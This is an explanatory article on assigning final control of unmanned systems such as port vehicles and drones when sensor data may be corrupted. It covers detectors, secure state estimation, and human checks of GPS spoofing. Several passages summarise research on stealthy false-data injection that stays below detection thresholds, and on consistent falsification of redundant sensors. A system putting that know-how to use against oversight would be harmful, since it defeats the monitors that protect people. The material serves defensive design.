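# Who should have final control of an unmanned system when its sensor data may be corrupted

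## What is final control authority, and how can sensor data be corrupted?

An unmanned system is a vehicle, machine or plant that operates with nobody at its controls, though people may supervise it from elsewhere. Examples include driverless taxis, automated warehouses and the self-driving carriers that move containers around a port. All of them act on sensor data. Sensor corruption is any condition in which the data reaching the controller differs materially from the truth, whether the cause is a fault, the environment or an attack. Final control authority is the power to make one's own command take effect when human and machine commands conflict. When the data is good, designers can often give that power to whichever performs better, the human or the machine. Corrupted data makes that comparison unreliable because it can mislead both at the same time.

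Suppose a driverless vehicle is carrying a container from the quay to the stacks at a container terminal. It navigates by global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, and its satellite position is wrong by 30 metres. That error could put it in another lane or on a path where people walk, but the control-room display shows it on its planned route, with no alarm. Who should be able to stop it? The candidates include the control-room operator, a crane driver who can see the vehicle, a worker on foot beside a stop button, and software on the vehicle itself.

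The display looks normal because of how the vehicle steers. If the planned position is *r*, the true position is *x*, and the error in the satellite fix is *b*, the receiver reports *y* = *x* + *b*. The controller receives only *y* and steers until *y* = *r*, which puts the vehicle at *x* = *r* − *b*. If *b* is 30 metres, the vehicle is 30 metres off its route while the tracking error on the screen, *r* − *y*, is zero. A more precise controller would just hold the vehicle closer to this wrong position. The operator might notice the icon jump if the error appeared suddenly, but the display might show nothing unusual if the error built up gradually, as it does in a drifting instrument.

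The 30 metres are invented, but ports are difficult places for satellite navigation. CHCNAV's *Harbour Terminal Application*, a page from a vendor with an interest in emphasising the problem, describes container stacks that cut vehicles off from the satellites and loaded ships that block half the sky at the quay. CORDIS's *Location and navigation system combines satellites and robotics to automate port operations* reports that LOGIMATIC, an EU project to automate manually driven straddle carriers (tall wheeled frames that lift a container between their legs), included a mechanism that detects outside interference with the positioning service. Such a detector is valuable, but somebody still has to decide who acts on its warning.

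### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, split the question of who is in control into four parts. Ability is the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and perform it, including resources such as time. Authority is what a party is allowed to do. Control is what a party actually does to influence events. Responsibility is a duty that a party is given beforehand and must answer to others for afterwards.

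In the yard, control, authority, ability and responsibility can each lie with a different party. The vehicle's software has control, since it alone is steering. The control-room operator has the authority to stop the vehicle. The crane driver can see the vehicle heading down the wrong lane, which is the part of ability that matters most at this moment, but has no button to stop it. Responsibility for a collision may well fall on the terminal company, whose managers were not watching. The crane driver may also assume that the operator has seen the problem, while the operator assumes that the vehicle will stop for obstacles, so nobody deals with it.

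Authority has two layers, permission to steer and permission to change who steers. An operator may keep the right to take over while the vehicle drives itself. In a conflict, the right to change who steers is mostly what matters.

The four-way split includes a rule that a party's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability. The operator in the example has full authority to stop the vehicle but, because the display is false, almost no ability to know that stopping is necessary. Blaming that operator for the crash would assign responsibility beyond ability. Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the software could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react, but the driver kept the right to override it because the law of the time required that.

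### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act without a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate, which lets nothing through while closed, and the person on the loop to a switch that can stop a running process. When humans are out of the loop, they take no part in the action.

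These labels fit individual functions better than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe an automated car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the person overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still influence the braking by setting the trigger distance in advance. The yard vehicle could likewise have an operator who approves each job, watches the driving, and has no part in the emergency stop.

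Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles when they set out a finer scale, with ten levels of automation. In the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000, it runs as follows:

- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. The person still decides and acts.
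- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and at level 9 does so only when its own program so determines.
- At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

A person can therefore block an action up to level 6. Through level 5, doing nothing is enough to block it, but at level 6 the person must object before the time runs out. From level 7 upwards, the person can find out about an action only after it has happened, and can then at best stop the next one.

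Baum and Laux point out that the scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as just another increment, although the person's role changes from a gate (the machine needs approval to act) to a switch (the machine acts unless stopped). This change matters a great deal for an unmanned system with bad data, because if the radio link fails or the operator looks away, a level 5 machine waits and a level 6 machine goes ahead. But requiring approval does not protect against a misled operator. Someone looking at the false yard display would approve the next move at level 5 as readily as they would let it pass at level 6.

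So the presence of a person is weak evidence of safety. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to suppliers and regulators using "human in the loop" as reassurance without showing that the human has any effect. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. They are mainly concerned with software that makes decisions about people and cases, and they accept that robotics has a real loop, from sensor to controller to actuator (the motor or brake that does the physical work), which a person can join. But a person in that loop is less help when the sensor is wrong, because they receive the same false data as the controller.

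### How sensor data goes wrong

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes combine. The accompanying toolkit simulates 94 of these faults at four levels of severity. Classification by origin suits an engineer who has to find and repair the cause. For deciding who should have final control, the effect on the controller matters more. That effect depends mostly on whether the sensor goes silent or reports something false, and on whether the fault affects one sensor or many.

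A missing message is easier to handle than a false one because software can detect that it hasn't arrived and switch to a fallback, which is the behaviour, controller or person that takes over when normal operation is no longer trustworthy. A false value arrives on time and in the right format, so the next component processes it as it would a true one. The receiver's failure becomes a fault in the steering controller, and the error passes from one component to the next until it affects the system's physical behaviour.

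The number of corrupted sensors matters because a single false reading may conflict with those from nearby sensors, while several readings falsified by the same event may agree perfectly. The second case is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or falsifies several supposedly independent components at once.

| Effect on the controller | Typical causes | Road | Factory | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
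| One sensor silent | Hardware fault | A lidar's laser fails | A temperature probe's wire breaks | A crane's antenna cable works loose |
| One sensor false | Hardware fault, poor calibration, dirt | A radar shows a "ghost" car after a reflection | A weighing scale drifts | One yard vehicle's position is 30 metres out |
| Many sensors silent | Jamming, loss of power or network | Every car on a stretch of road loses its satellite position | A network failure cuts off a production line's sensors | Several cranes lose their position together |
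| Many sensors false | Spoofing, altered data, severe weather | Snow clutters camera and lidar together | Someone alters readings on the plant's network | A whole fleet's positions shift by the same amount |

An account of corrupted sensor data should start with ordinary faults. Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert* lists bad installation, poorly placed antennas and faulty equipment as the usual causes of trouble with satellite reception at sea. It says the signs are an intermittent signal, no signal or an incorrect one, so a simple wiring problem can lead to either missing or false data. False readings from one sensor can be enough to cause a catastrophe, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

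Dirt and weather are harder to classify. Fog and snow scatter light, which degrades cameras and lidar together, but Possenti and colleagues note that radar works much better in bad weather. Mud usually affects one camera, but that camera keeps delivering pictures at the normal rate, so software that checks only whether pictures arrive won't detect a fault. The controller may then treat the road as empty when the camera can't see it.

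Structures such as bridges can also corrupt position data, even in good weather. *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy* (2026) describes tests of a satellite receiver on an inland waterway. The receiver used RTK, which refines satellite positions with corrections from a reference station. When the vessel passed under a bridge, the corrections degraded and the reported position began to fluctuate. When the corrections returned, the position jumped by more than a metre along the vessel's track. Inertial sensors, which estimate movement from acceleration and rotation, smoothed the gap but did not remove every jump. In this case, a controller would have been wrong to trust the position as soon as the signal returned.

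Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver loses it, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. According to a briefing by ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, jamming mainly makes satellite navigation ineffective or degraded for users across an area, so it can cause widespread loss of signal. Jamming has already affected ports. Scott's *Jamming Signals Criminal Activity in Intermodal Ports* recounts a disruption that stopped two cranes at a terminal on the US East Coast, and Haley and Goward's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (2026) describes interference that ships met on the approach to Long Beach. In ITU's *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025), the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed "grave concern" about increasing cases of both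 jamming and spoofing.

False positions have affected ordinary drivers too. Gov.pl's *When GPS lies* describes reports from 2025 that apps had placed cars from the Gdańsk area in the middle of Puck Bay or on Russian territory. Customers of car-sharing services could not unlock a car or end a rental. Anyone who looks at the map can spot errors that large, but a yard vehicle shown 30 metres from its true position still appears to be in a plausible place.

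Data can also be altered on its way to the controller, after a working sensor has measured correctly. There is less evidence of this from factories and warehouses. *Barcode scanner flaw exposes warehouse cyber risks* (Strong, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a weakness in a wireless barcode scanner that could give outsiders access to warehouse networks. This is a possible way in, not a known case of falsified readings. Altered data still belongs with the problems that affect many sensors, because a network carries the readings of every device attached to it.

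### What makes a right to override useful

An operator who sees only the machine's data will be misled by any errors in it. In the yard, the control room has only the planned position and the reported one. Because the two agree, even an attentive, well-trained operator cannot detect the 30-metre error from them. A right to override is useful only when the person has independent information, enough time and a working command path. Wilson and colleagues apply a similar test to any claim of human oversight, asking what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

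Baum and Laux supply a helpful test of independence, which is whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system's own picture of the situation. An operator with a camera view of the lane could have, but one with only the map could not. Adding a second satellite receiver would not help much if the same interference reached both. A backup also does not help if it never comes into use. Scott reports that, according to Sarah Mahmood of the US Department of Homeland Security, backup systems often stay idle because the GPS receiver does not detect the problem.

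At 20 kilometres an hour, the yard vehicle covers 30 metres in about five and a half seconds. In that time, the operator has to notice the discrepancy, work out which source to trust and send the command, and the vehicle has to brake.

The command path is the easiest condition to overlook. A stop command that travels over the same network as the corrupted readings may fail along with them. Scott mentions cargo thieves who used two jammers against mobile-phone signals, and a remote stop that relied on the mobile network would not work near such a jammer. The content of the command matters too. A vehicle can obey "brake now" without knowing its position, but "return to the depot" makes it navigate by the corrupted data, so the operator can override the vehicle and still not get a safe result.

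By these conditions, the control-room operator is the least suited of the four candidates in the yard to have final control, despite having the formal authority. The worker on foot can see the vehicle and can stop it if the button is wired directly to the brakes and there is time to reach it. The crane driver can also see the vehicle but needs a way to stop it. A short-range laser scanner on the vehicle, connected to the brakes and not reliant on satellite position, may prevent collisions better than any of the three people, though it would not stop a vehicle from driving down an empty but forbidden lane. The same conditions apply to software that overrules a person. If it cancels a command because of the corrupted position, it is no better suited to final control than the operator with the false map.

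## How can a machine tell that its sensors are wrong, and when can it not?

Software on an unmanned system can't observe the truth directly, but it can check each sensor reading against a prediction or against other sensors. Both checks work well when one sensor suddenly goes wrong. They are less effective when the error grows slowly, and they can fail altogether when one cause falsifies most of the sensors in the same way.

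### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A prediction needs a model of how the system moves. Engineers often write the model as two equations, with *k* counting the time steps:

*x*(*k*+1) = *A x*(*k*) + *B u*(*k*) + *w*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *C x*(*k*) + *v*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)

The state, *x*, is the list of numbers that describes the system, such as its position and speed. The command is *u*. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes what the command adds. The readings are *y*, and *C* specifies which parts of the state each sensor measures. Ordinary random disturbances are *w* in the motion and *v* in the measurements. The last term, *e*, is the corruption. It has one entry per sensor, which is zero if that sensor is healthy. In the container yard, the satellite receiver's 30-metre error is the only non-zero entry.

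Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, set out the standard test, which uses a Kalman filter (an algorithm that blends predictions with noisy readings):

1. The filter applies the model and the last command to its current estimate of the state, which gives a predicted state *x̂* and a predicted reading *C x̂*.
2. The software subtracts this from the actual reading. The difference, *d* = *y* − *C x̂*, is the residual.
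3. It scales the residual by its normal spread. For one sensor, *z* = *d*²/*σ*², where *σ* is the residual's standard deviation when everything is healthy. For several sensors, *z* = *d*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*d*, where the matrix *Σ* records how much the residuals vary, separately and together.
4. If *z* exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. A plain filter then corrects its estimate part of the way towards the reading, alarm or no alarm, and the cycle starts again.

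Suppose the yard vehicle is moving at 20 kilometres an hour and its receiver reports ten times a second. If the last estimate put it 100.0 metres along its lane, the model predicts about 100.6 for the next reading. Let *σ* be half a metre. A reading of 100.9 gives a residual of 0.3 metres and a *z* of 0.36, which is unremarkable. A reading of 130.6 gives a residual of 30 metres and a *z* of 3,600, which exceeds any sensible threshold.

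The control-room display missed the error because it compared the reported position with the planned one, and the controller makes those two match. The residual test can catch the error because it compares the reported position with where the commands should have taken the vehicle.

Tadj (2026), in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production*, simulated a perishable-goods plant with an energy meter that read too low. A simple range check, which looks for readings outside their normal band, found the error in 92% of runs when the controller did not react to the false reading. When the controller did react, it pulled the reading back towards its target, and the check found the error in only 14% of runs. A residual detector found it in 89% of runs under the same feedback.

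Tadj also tried residual detection on recordings from HAI, an industrial testbed, using a model trained on normal operation of the testbed's boiler process. It found 32 of 34 attacks, with about one false alarm every four days, while a range check found 21. The attacks changed setpoints or valve commands, and only some also falsified a reading, so the result is good evidence that prediction exposes inconsistencies in a real controlled process but weaker evidence that it detects false sensor data.

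### False alarms and missed errors

The designer has to choose the threshold, and every choice has a drawback. When the sensors are working properly and the noise follows a bell curve, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution, so Tunga and colleagues can calculate the threshold from the false-alarm rate the designer will accept.

For the yard vehicle's single receiver, a threshold of 6.6 gives a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings, which at ten readings a second is one every ten seconds on average. Reducing that to one a day requires a threshold of about 24. The lower threshold flags residuals above 1.3 metres, and the higher one flags those above 2.4 metres. If the position suddenly went wrong by 2 metres, the lower threshold would catch the error on the first reading about 92% of the time, and the higher one only about 20%.

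One remedy is to add up evidence over several readings. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + *z*(*k*) − *a*)

The allowance *a* is at least as large as the average *z* of healthy sensors, so the total keeps returning to zero under ordinary noise. A small error that persists raises the total until it crosses the threshold, but this takes time. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) describes two trade-offs for vehicle navigation. The number of readings trades response time against sensitivity, and the threshold trades sensitivity against false alarms.

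Even when a detector accumulates evidence over time, making it more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Tadj's detector applies a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test to each sensor's scaled residual. Lowering its threshold from 8.5 to 7 raised detection of a false inventory count from 29% of runs to 53%, and detection of a slowly growing energy error from 15% to 25%. It also raised false alarms from about 1.5% of the ten-hour runs to 5%.

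How far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how often corruption occurs. Tadj calculates that if one run in a hundred contained an attack, about half the alarms from a detector that caught 89% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate would be false. An operator would have good reason to doubt each alarm, even though the detector was working as designed.

All of this depends on the model being accurate. When Tadj gave the simulated plant parameters that differed randomly from the filter's, typically by 20%, 41% of healthy runs triggered a false alarm. Recalibrating on the altered plants brought false alarms back down, but detection of the energy-meter error fell from 84% with an exact model to 24%. A loaded container vehicle brakes and turns differently from an empty one, so a detector that ignores the load would have a similar problem.

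### Comparing sensors with one another

If several sensors measure the same quantity, software can compare them without a model of motion. Suppose five independent instruments measure a position whose true value is about 100 metres, and two of them are wrong. The five readings are 99.8, 100.0, 100.1, 140 and 141. Their mean is 116.2, about 16 metres from the nearest reading. Their median, the middle value after sorting, is 100.1.

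A third false value changes the picture:

| Readings (metres) | False values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8, 100.0, 100.1, 140, 141 | 2 | 116.2 | 100.1 |
| 99.8, 100.0, 120, 140, 141 | 3 | 120.2 | 120 |
| 99.8, 100.0, 140, 141, 142 | 3 | 124.6 | 140 |
| 60, 99.8, 100.0, 140, 141 | 3 | 108.2 | 100.0 |

With two false values, the median always lies within the range of the three good ones. This is no longer guaranteed with three, and in the second row the median is the third false value. The last row shows that three errors do not always ruin the result, because faults may cancel out in the sorting if they push in opposite directions, though not if they push the same way.

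A machine needs fewer sensors to detect a fault than to correct it. If two sensors disagree, the machine can tell that something is wrong, but not which sensor is wrong. When Tadj's simulated plant had two energy meters and one raised an alarm, the software therefore discarded both. Versions that discarded only the meter with the alarm sometimes removed the good one.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

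Most machines carry a mixture of sensors, such as satellite receivers, wheel-speed sensors and cameras, rather than five copies of the same instrument. These sensors measure different parts of the machine's state. The theory of secure state estimation extends the counting argument to such mixtures.

The main result comes from *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) and *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013). Both papers use the two equations above without the random terms *w* and *v*, and allow up to *q* entries of *e* to take any value. A system is observable if its readings over time are enough to work out its state. In Shoukry and Tabuada's form, the result is that software can always recover the true state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if the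 system stays observable after any 2*q* sensors are removed.

The factor of two arises because two different states could each explain the readings if some *q* sensors were false. The false sensors may be different in each explanation, so the two explanations together can rule out up to 2*q* sensors. The remaining sensors fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, only one state can fit them, so the two states must be the same. Otherwise, in some situations, no software could tell which explanation is true because both produce exactly the same data.

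If five instruments all measure position, removing any four leaves one, so the system can tolerate two false ones, the same number as the median. A vehicle with three position receivers and two wheel-speed sensors also has five sensors, but it can tolerate only one false one. Removing any two leaves at least one position receiver, and software can also work out speed from its readings over time. Removing four might leave only a wheel-speed sensor, which can measure how far the vehicle has moved but not where it started.

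Shoukry and Tabuada point out that once half or more of the sensors are corrupted, no method can guarantee a correct estimate of the system's state. A better controller does not remove this limit. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a feedback controller can stabilise a linear system despite corrupted sensors, the sensor data must also be good enough to recover the state.

The guarantee rests on assumptions that real machines meet only roughly. The model must be linear and exactly known, the uncorrupted sensors must be free of noise, and the designer needs an upper limit on how many sensors can be corrupted. The same sensors must stay corrupted throughout the period in question. Fawzi and colleagues justify that last assumption for attacks by arguing that an attacker needs time to gain control of a sensor. It fits weather, glare or a bridge overhead less well, because these can affect different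 sensors from one moment to the next.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) applies the same removal test to systems with noise, and *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends it to nonlinear systems. The test can also require a lot of checking. If three of 20 sensors might be false, a designer who checks every case has to consider 38,760 ways of removing six.

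### Errors that fit the model

A residual test can only find readings that conflict with its predictions, so it may miss an error that resembles something the system could really have done.

Slow drift is a common sensor error that is hard to detect. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading, so a small error becomes part of the next prediction. The estimate follows the drift and the residual stays small. In Tadj's simulations, the filter absorbed a false inventory count within about half an hour, so the detector found only 29% of those errors, compared with 98% of equally large errors in the spoilage index. It found a slow energy drift in only 15% of runs, typically about five hours after the drift began.

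*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the exact condition under which false readings can destabilise a linear system without triggering its failure detector, and a way to make the system more resilient. Their later paper, *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, shows how to calculate the furthest an attacker can push a system without triggering a chi-squared test.

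This kind of calculation helps whoever has to assign final control, because the absence of an alarm means only that any error is probably below a certain size, which may still be too large. If the yard vehicle could drift 3 metres without an alarm and has 1 metre of clearance on each side, the absence of an alarm is no reason to let the software overrule a worker who presses the stop button.

Faster or more precise sensors do not necessarily help a machine detect false readings. Tadj tried faster sampling and sensors up to 16 times more precise in a noisy version of the plant, and detection of the energy-meter error stayed between 10% and 20%. The plant's energy use varied so much that a false reading looked like a real change. More precise sensors also made undetected errors more harmful, because the filter gave their readings more weight. Adding a second energy meter, with both meters reporting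 at every time step, raised detection from 9% to 86%.

That improvement depends on the meters failing separately. When Tadj let an attacker who knew how the detector worked falsify both meters consistently, the plant's tracking cost, a penalty for straying from its targets, rose by 167%, compared with 93% with a single meter. The detector did not detect the attack. The filter gave more weight to two meters that agreed than to one.

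Common-cause failure undermines sensor counting in the same way. If one source of interference shifts all five position receivers by 30 metres, they might all read about 130 metres instead of 100. They would still agree closely, but their median would be wrong by 30 metres. If each of five sensors is false 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more are false together about once in 100,000 readings. If a single event also falsifies all five once in 1,000 readings, the total risk is about a hundred times higher, and adding a sixth receiver of the same kind would barely change it.

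The useful count is therefore the number of separate causes it would take to falsify most of the sensors. Five satellite receivers may count as one. A satellite receiver, a wheel-speed sensor and a laser scanner that recognises fixed walls come closer to counting as three, if their readings do not all pass through the same network device.

The machine's own commands are another source of independent information. In Tadj's simulations, one attack replaced current readings with a recording of normal ones. The recorded readings agreed with one another, but they did not change as they should have in response to the controller's current commands. With good sensors, the residual detector found the mismatch in every run, after a median of half an hour.

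### Finding the false sensor and carrying on

By the time an alarm sounds, the filter has usually mixed some false readings into its estimate. Tadj's software therefore stops using the suspect sensor, works out roughly when the trouble began, returns to the estimate it stored at that time and recalculates everything since without that sensor. With good sensors and an exact model, this cut the increase caused by the energy-meter error from 71% to 9%.

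The weak point is choosing which sensor to drop. One of Tadj's simulated attacks falsified the inventory count while keeping the count's own residual small. The corrupted estimate conflicted with readings from the uncorrupted energy and spoilage sensors, and this raised the alarms. The software dropped an uncorrupted sensor and kept the falsified one, so the defence did not reduce the damage.

Andersson and Dán (2026), in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, address this problem with a method named LASE-AD. It starts with a map of which sensors feed into which parts of the estimate. Each time a residual detector raises an alert or stays quiet, the method updates a probability that each sensor is corrupted. In the simplest case, with one sensor and one detector, this is Bayes' rule:

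*P*(false | alert) = *p h* / (*p h* + (1 − *p*) *f*)

Here *p* is the probability before the alert that the sensor is false, *h* is the chance of an alert when the sensor is false, and *f* is the chance of one when it is healthy. With *h* at 70% and *f* at 5%, close to the settings in Andersson and Dán's experiment, one alert raises the probability that the sensor is false from 5% to 42%. A second, independent alert would raise it to 91%. Real alerts tend to come in runs, so the method also takes the previous alert into account to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

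When the probability is in an uncertain middle range, LASE-AD can test the suspect sensor. It predicts the next readings for a healthy sensor and for a false one, then chooses a command that makes the two predictions as different as possible while keeping the system within safe limits in either case. A driver who suspects the speedometer might similarly brake gently and watch the needle. The next readings indicate which assumption is more likely, and the software drops any sensor it now rates as unreliable and recalculates the estimate.

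Andersson and Dán tested LASE-AD in simulation on a cart that balances a pole, using a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial sensor. They ran each attack scenario 50 times. In the longer attacks, the pole fell every time with every comparison method, including several filters designed to resist outliers and one that ignored all sensors after an alarm. Both versions of LASE-AD failed significantly less often, and the version that ran experiments did better than the passive one, especially when several sensors gave false readings. When the encoder had recovered but the inertial sensor's readings were still false, the passive version continued treating the encoder as unreliable for longer.

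A cart and pole is much simpler than a loaded vehicle moving among people, and Andersson and Dán leave tests on real aerial and ground vehicles to future work. Two of the method's assumptions need particular care on such vehicles. The safety check covers only the two explanations being compared, so a test manoeuvre could be unsafe if a different sensor is giving false data. The method also assumes that sensors fail independently, which simplifies the calculation. But jamming or fog can affect several sensors at once, and the resulting probabilities could be badly wrong in such a common-cause failure.

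*MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on a separate program to detect faulty sensor data. After that program raises an alarm, the system reconstructs the traffic data for a junction before passing it to the software that controls the lights. It fills the gaps with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy data back into clean data, using the remaining sensors, recent traffic and the last signal phase. The system does not change the control software.

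In simulations based on traffic from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, MDRC cut average travel time by 6.77% when noise or attacks distorted the readings. When sensors were missing, it cut travel time by 12.75% compared with an earlier recovery method, RobustLight. The results varied widely. With half the sensors missing, one controller in Hangzhou did 52% better with MDRC than with RobustLight, while another in Jinan did about 21% worse. When trained in other cities, MDRC also did worse on one New York network with missing data.

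Li and colleagues also tested MDRC outside simulation. They took an hour of real roadside measurements, switched off half of the 12 channels and found that MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern. In another test, they connected the system to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller for a little over nine hours. They estimate that processing took about 38 milliseconds of each one-second control cycle, which is fast enough for use. However, the nine-hour run tested integration and timing rather than recovery from false data on a live road.

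Whether a rebuilt reading is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. MDRC supplies a plausible estimate of how many vehicles are waiting, and an error mostly causes delay, since the commercial controller still enforces the signal timings. The same approach could not reveal a person standing in front of a yard vehicle if no working sensor had detected them. A system can reasonably keep optimising with estimated data, but it should not use an estimate as proof that a path is clear.

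### What an alarm should contain

If an alarm shows only "position fault", the yard operator still has to find out which source is wrong and which commands are safe. An automatic arbiter, software that decides whose command to carry out, would need the same information.

The methods above already calculate most of what is missing. LASE-AD calculates a probability for each sensor, and Tadj's software estimates when the error began. *A digital twin and deep-learning ensemble for cyber attack detection* describes a detector for industrial plants that sends a second program the pattern of residuals, a weight for each sensor and the recent commands. The second program uses these to classify the problem, and the system then either shows operators the evidence or switches to a safe-control mode.

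For the yard vehicle, a useful message might read, "Satellite position probably false (90%) since 14:02:10; wheel speed and laser scanner consistent; braking unaffected; route-following unreliable." The operator could then order a stop immediately and would know not to send the vehicle back to the depot. They could also use the onset time to work out which earlier positions to distrust. If several sensor faults share a cause, the message should group them, because three receivers that agree while affected by the same jammer provide only one piece of evidence.

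The percentage a detector attaches to an alarm needs as much scrutiny as the alarm itself. A figure of 90% is useful if the sensor is wrong in about nine out of ten such cases, but the designer can check this only against recorded or simulated faults. For a kind of corruption the detector has never encountered, "cannot tell" is a more accurate output than a number, and whoever has final control needs to be able to receive it.

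## Can a human operator catch a false reading that the machine misses?

A person can catch a false reading that the machine misses if they can compare it with a source the machine does not use. In the container yard, that could be a radio call from the crane driver, or a camera feed that shows the vehicle in lane 7 when the map puts it in lane 5. Neither source depends on the satellite receiver, so even an error that grew too slowly for the residual test to detect would show up as a mismatch.

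Much of this advantage comes from the extra source rather than the person. Software that could read lane numbers from the camera could make the same comparison every second, long after a person would get bored. People add most when the evidence comes in a form that nobody has programmed the machine to use, such as a voice on the radio or a sense that a process is behaving oddly. *Humans in incident response* (2020), from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), describes a nuclear reactor operator who noticed the effects of a cyberattack during an exercise because they knew how the reactor normally behaved.

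### The Duke drone experiments

In an early Duke University experiment, reported in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018), each participant supervised several simulated drones and checked their GPS positions, which might be false, against a camera view. In 65% of the sessions, the success rate in detecting false positions was above 80%. However, 17% of participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged a position.

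Elfar, Zhu and colleagues describe the set-up in more detail in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*. The operator's screen had a map and a video window. The map showed each drone where its GPS receiver placed it, while the video showed the ground below its true position. Participants completed two timed missions, one with a light workload and one with a heavy one, in which they sent drones to a series of targets and did a visual task at each. At random moments, the system prompted them to check a drone's position. They then opened the video, compared it with the map and reported whether the two matched.

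The 36 participants made 641 attempts and relied on three kinds of feature:

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The weighted average error rate is about 17%. Participants did best when they compared road patterns, but they chose what to compare and may have chosen roads in places that were easier to recognise anyway. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modelled the order of operators' actions and found two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to a correct detection. Teaching all operators the same routine might therefore help less than giving them a clearer view.

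The comparison works only if the wrong place looks different from the right one. To predict where operators would make mistakes, Elfar and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the two locations looked in each of 100 pairs. They then trained a model to predict those ratings from the terrain, roads and landmarks. A container yard would be a hard case because one lane between stacks looks much like the next, and large painted lane numbers might help the operator there more than a sharper camera would.

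### Deciding when to check

Operators can't check every drone all the time, so Elfar and colleagues worked out when to ask them for a check. They modeled the flight as a game between the drone and its operator on one side and a hidden adversary on the other. The adversary can push the drone slightly off its heading at each step. They excluded larger pushes, assuming an automatic detector would catch them. Only a correct check by the operator gives the drone its true position.

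This hidden information is awkward for standard game-solving software, which would produce a plan that relied on knowing where the drone really was. Elfar and colleagues got round this by changing the order of play:

1. The drone commits to a sequence of moves and updates only its believed position.
2. The adversary's responses to those moves are then played out, which gives the true position.
3. The operator makes a check, with a chance of success that depends on how different the two places look.
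4. If the check succeeds, the drone corrects its believed position and a new round begins. Otherwise it continues with the old belief, and may fly on or ask for another check.

The software searches for the route and checking times that give the highest guaranteed chance of avoiding hazard zones and completing a correct check at an acceptable point on the route, whatever the adversary does.

In a case study on a 10-by-10 grid, the guaranteed accuracy of a check fell as the drone flew further without one. Checking after six steps kept the detour short and was about as accurate as checking after seven or eight. Beyond nine steps, no route could guarantee that the drone would avoid the hazard zones before its check. Over the whole mission, the drone needed more than four checks to have any chance of reaching the target in the worst case.

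That number applies to one map and a very capable adversary, so it is not a general rule for drones. The model also included no attacks in the first stretch of the flight and did not account for the operator's skill, workload or any effect of repeating the task. One successful check at the start offers little protection against an error that grows later.

Operators also need time to inspect the pictures. In a follow-up test, participants chose which of two places was less likely to be confused with the target. Those with enough time tended to choose places that a drone under attack could reach from the software's safer route, which supports the software's choice. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference and said they had not had time to inspect the lower picture.

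### What one human alarm is worth

An error rate of 17% may sound tolerable, but it makes a single human alarm weak evidence when false positions are rare. As an illustration, suppose that spoofing is present in 1% of checks and that operators are wrong 17% of the time in both directions. They miss 17% of false positions and raise an alarm over 17% of true ones. Out of 10,000 checks:

- 100 involve spoofing, and operators raise an alarm in 83 of them.
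- 9,900 do not, and operators raise an alarm in 1,683 of them.

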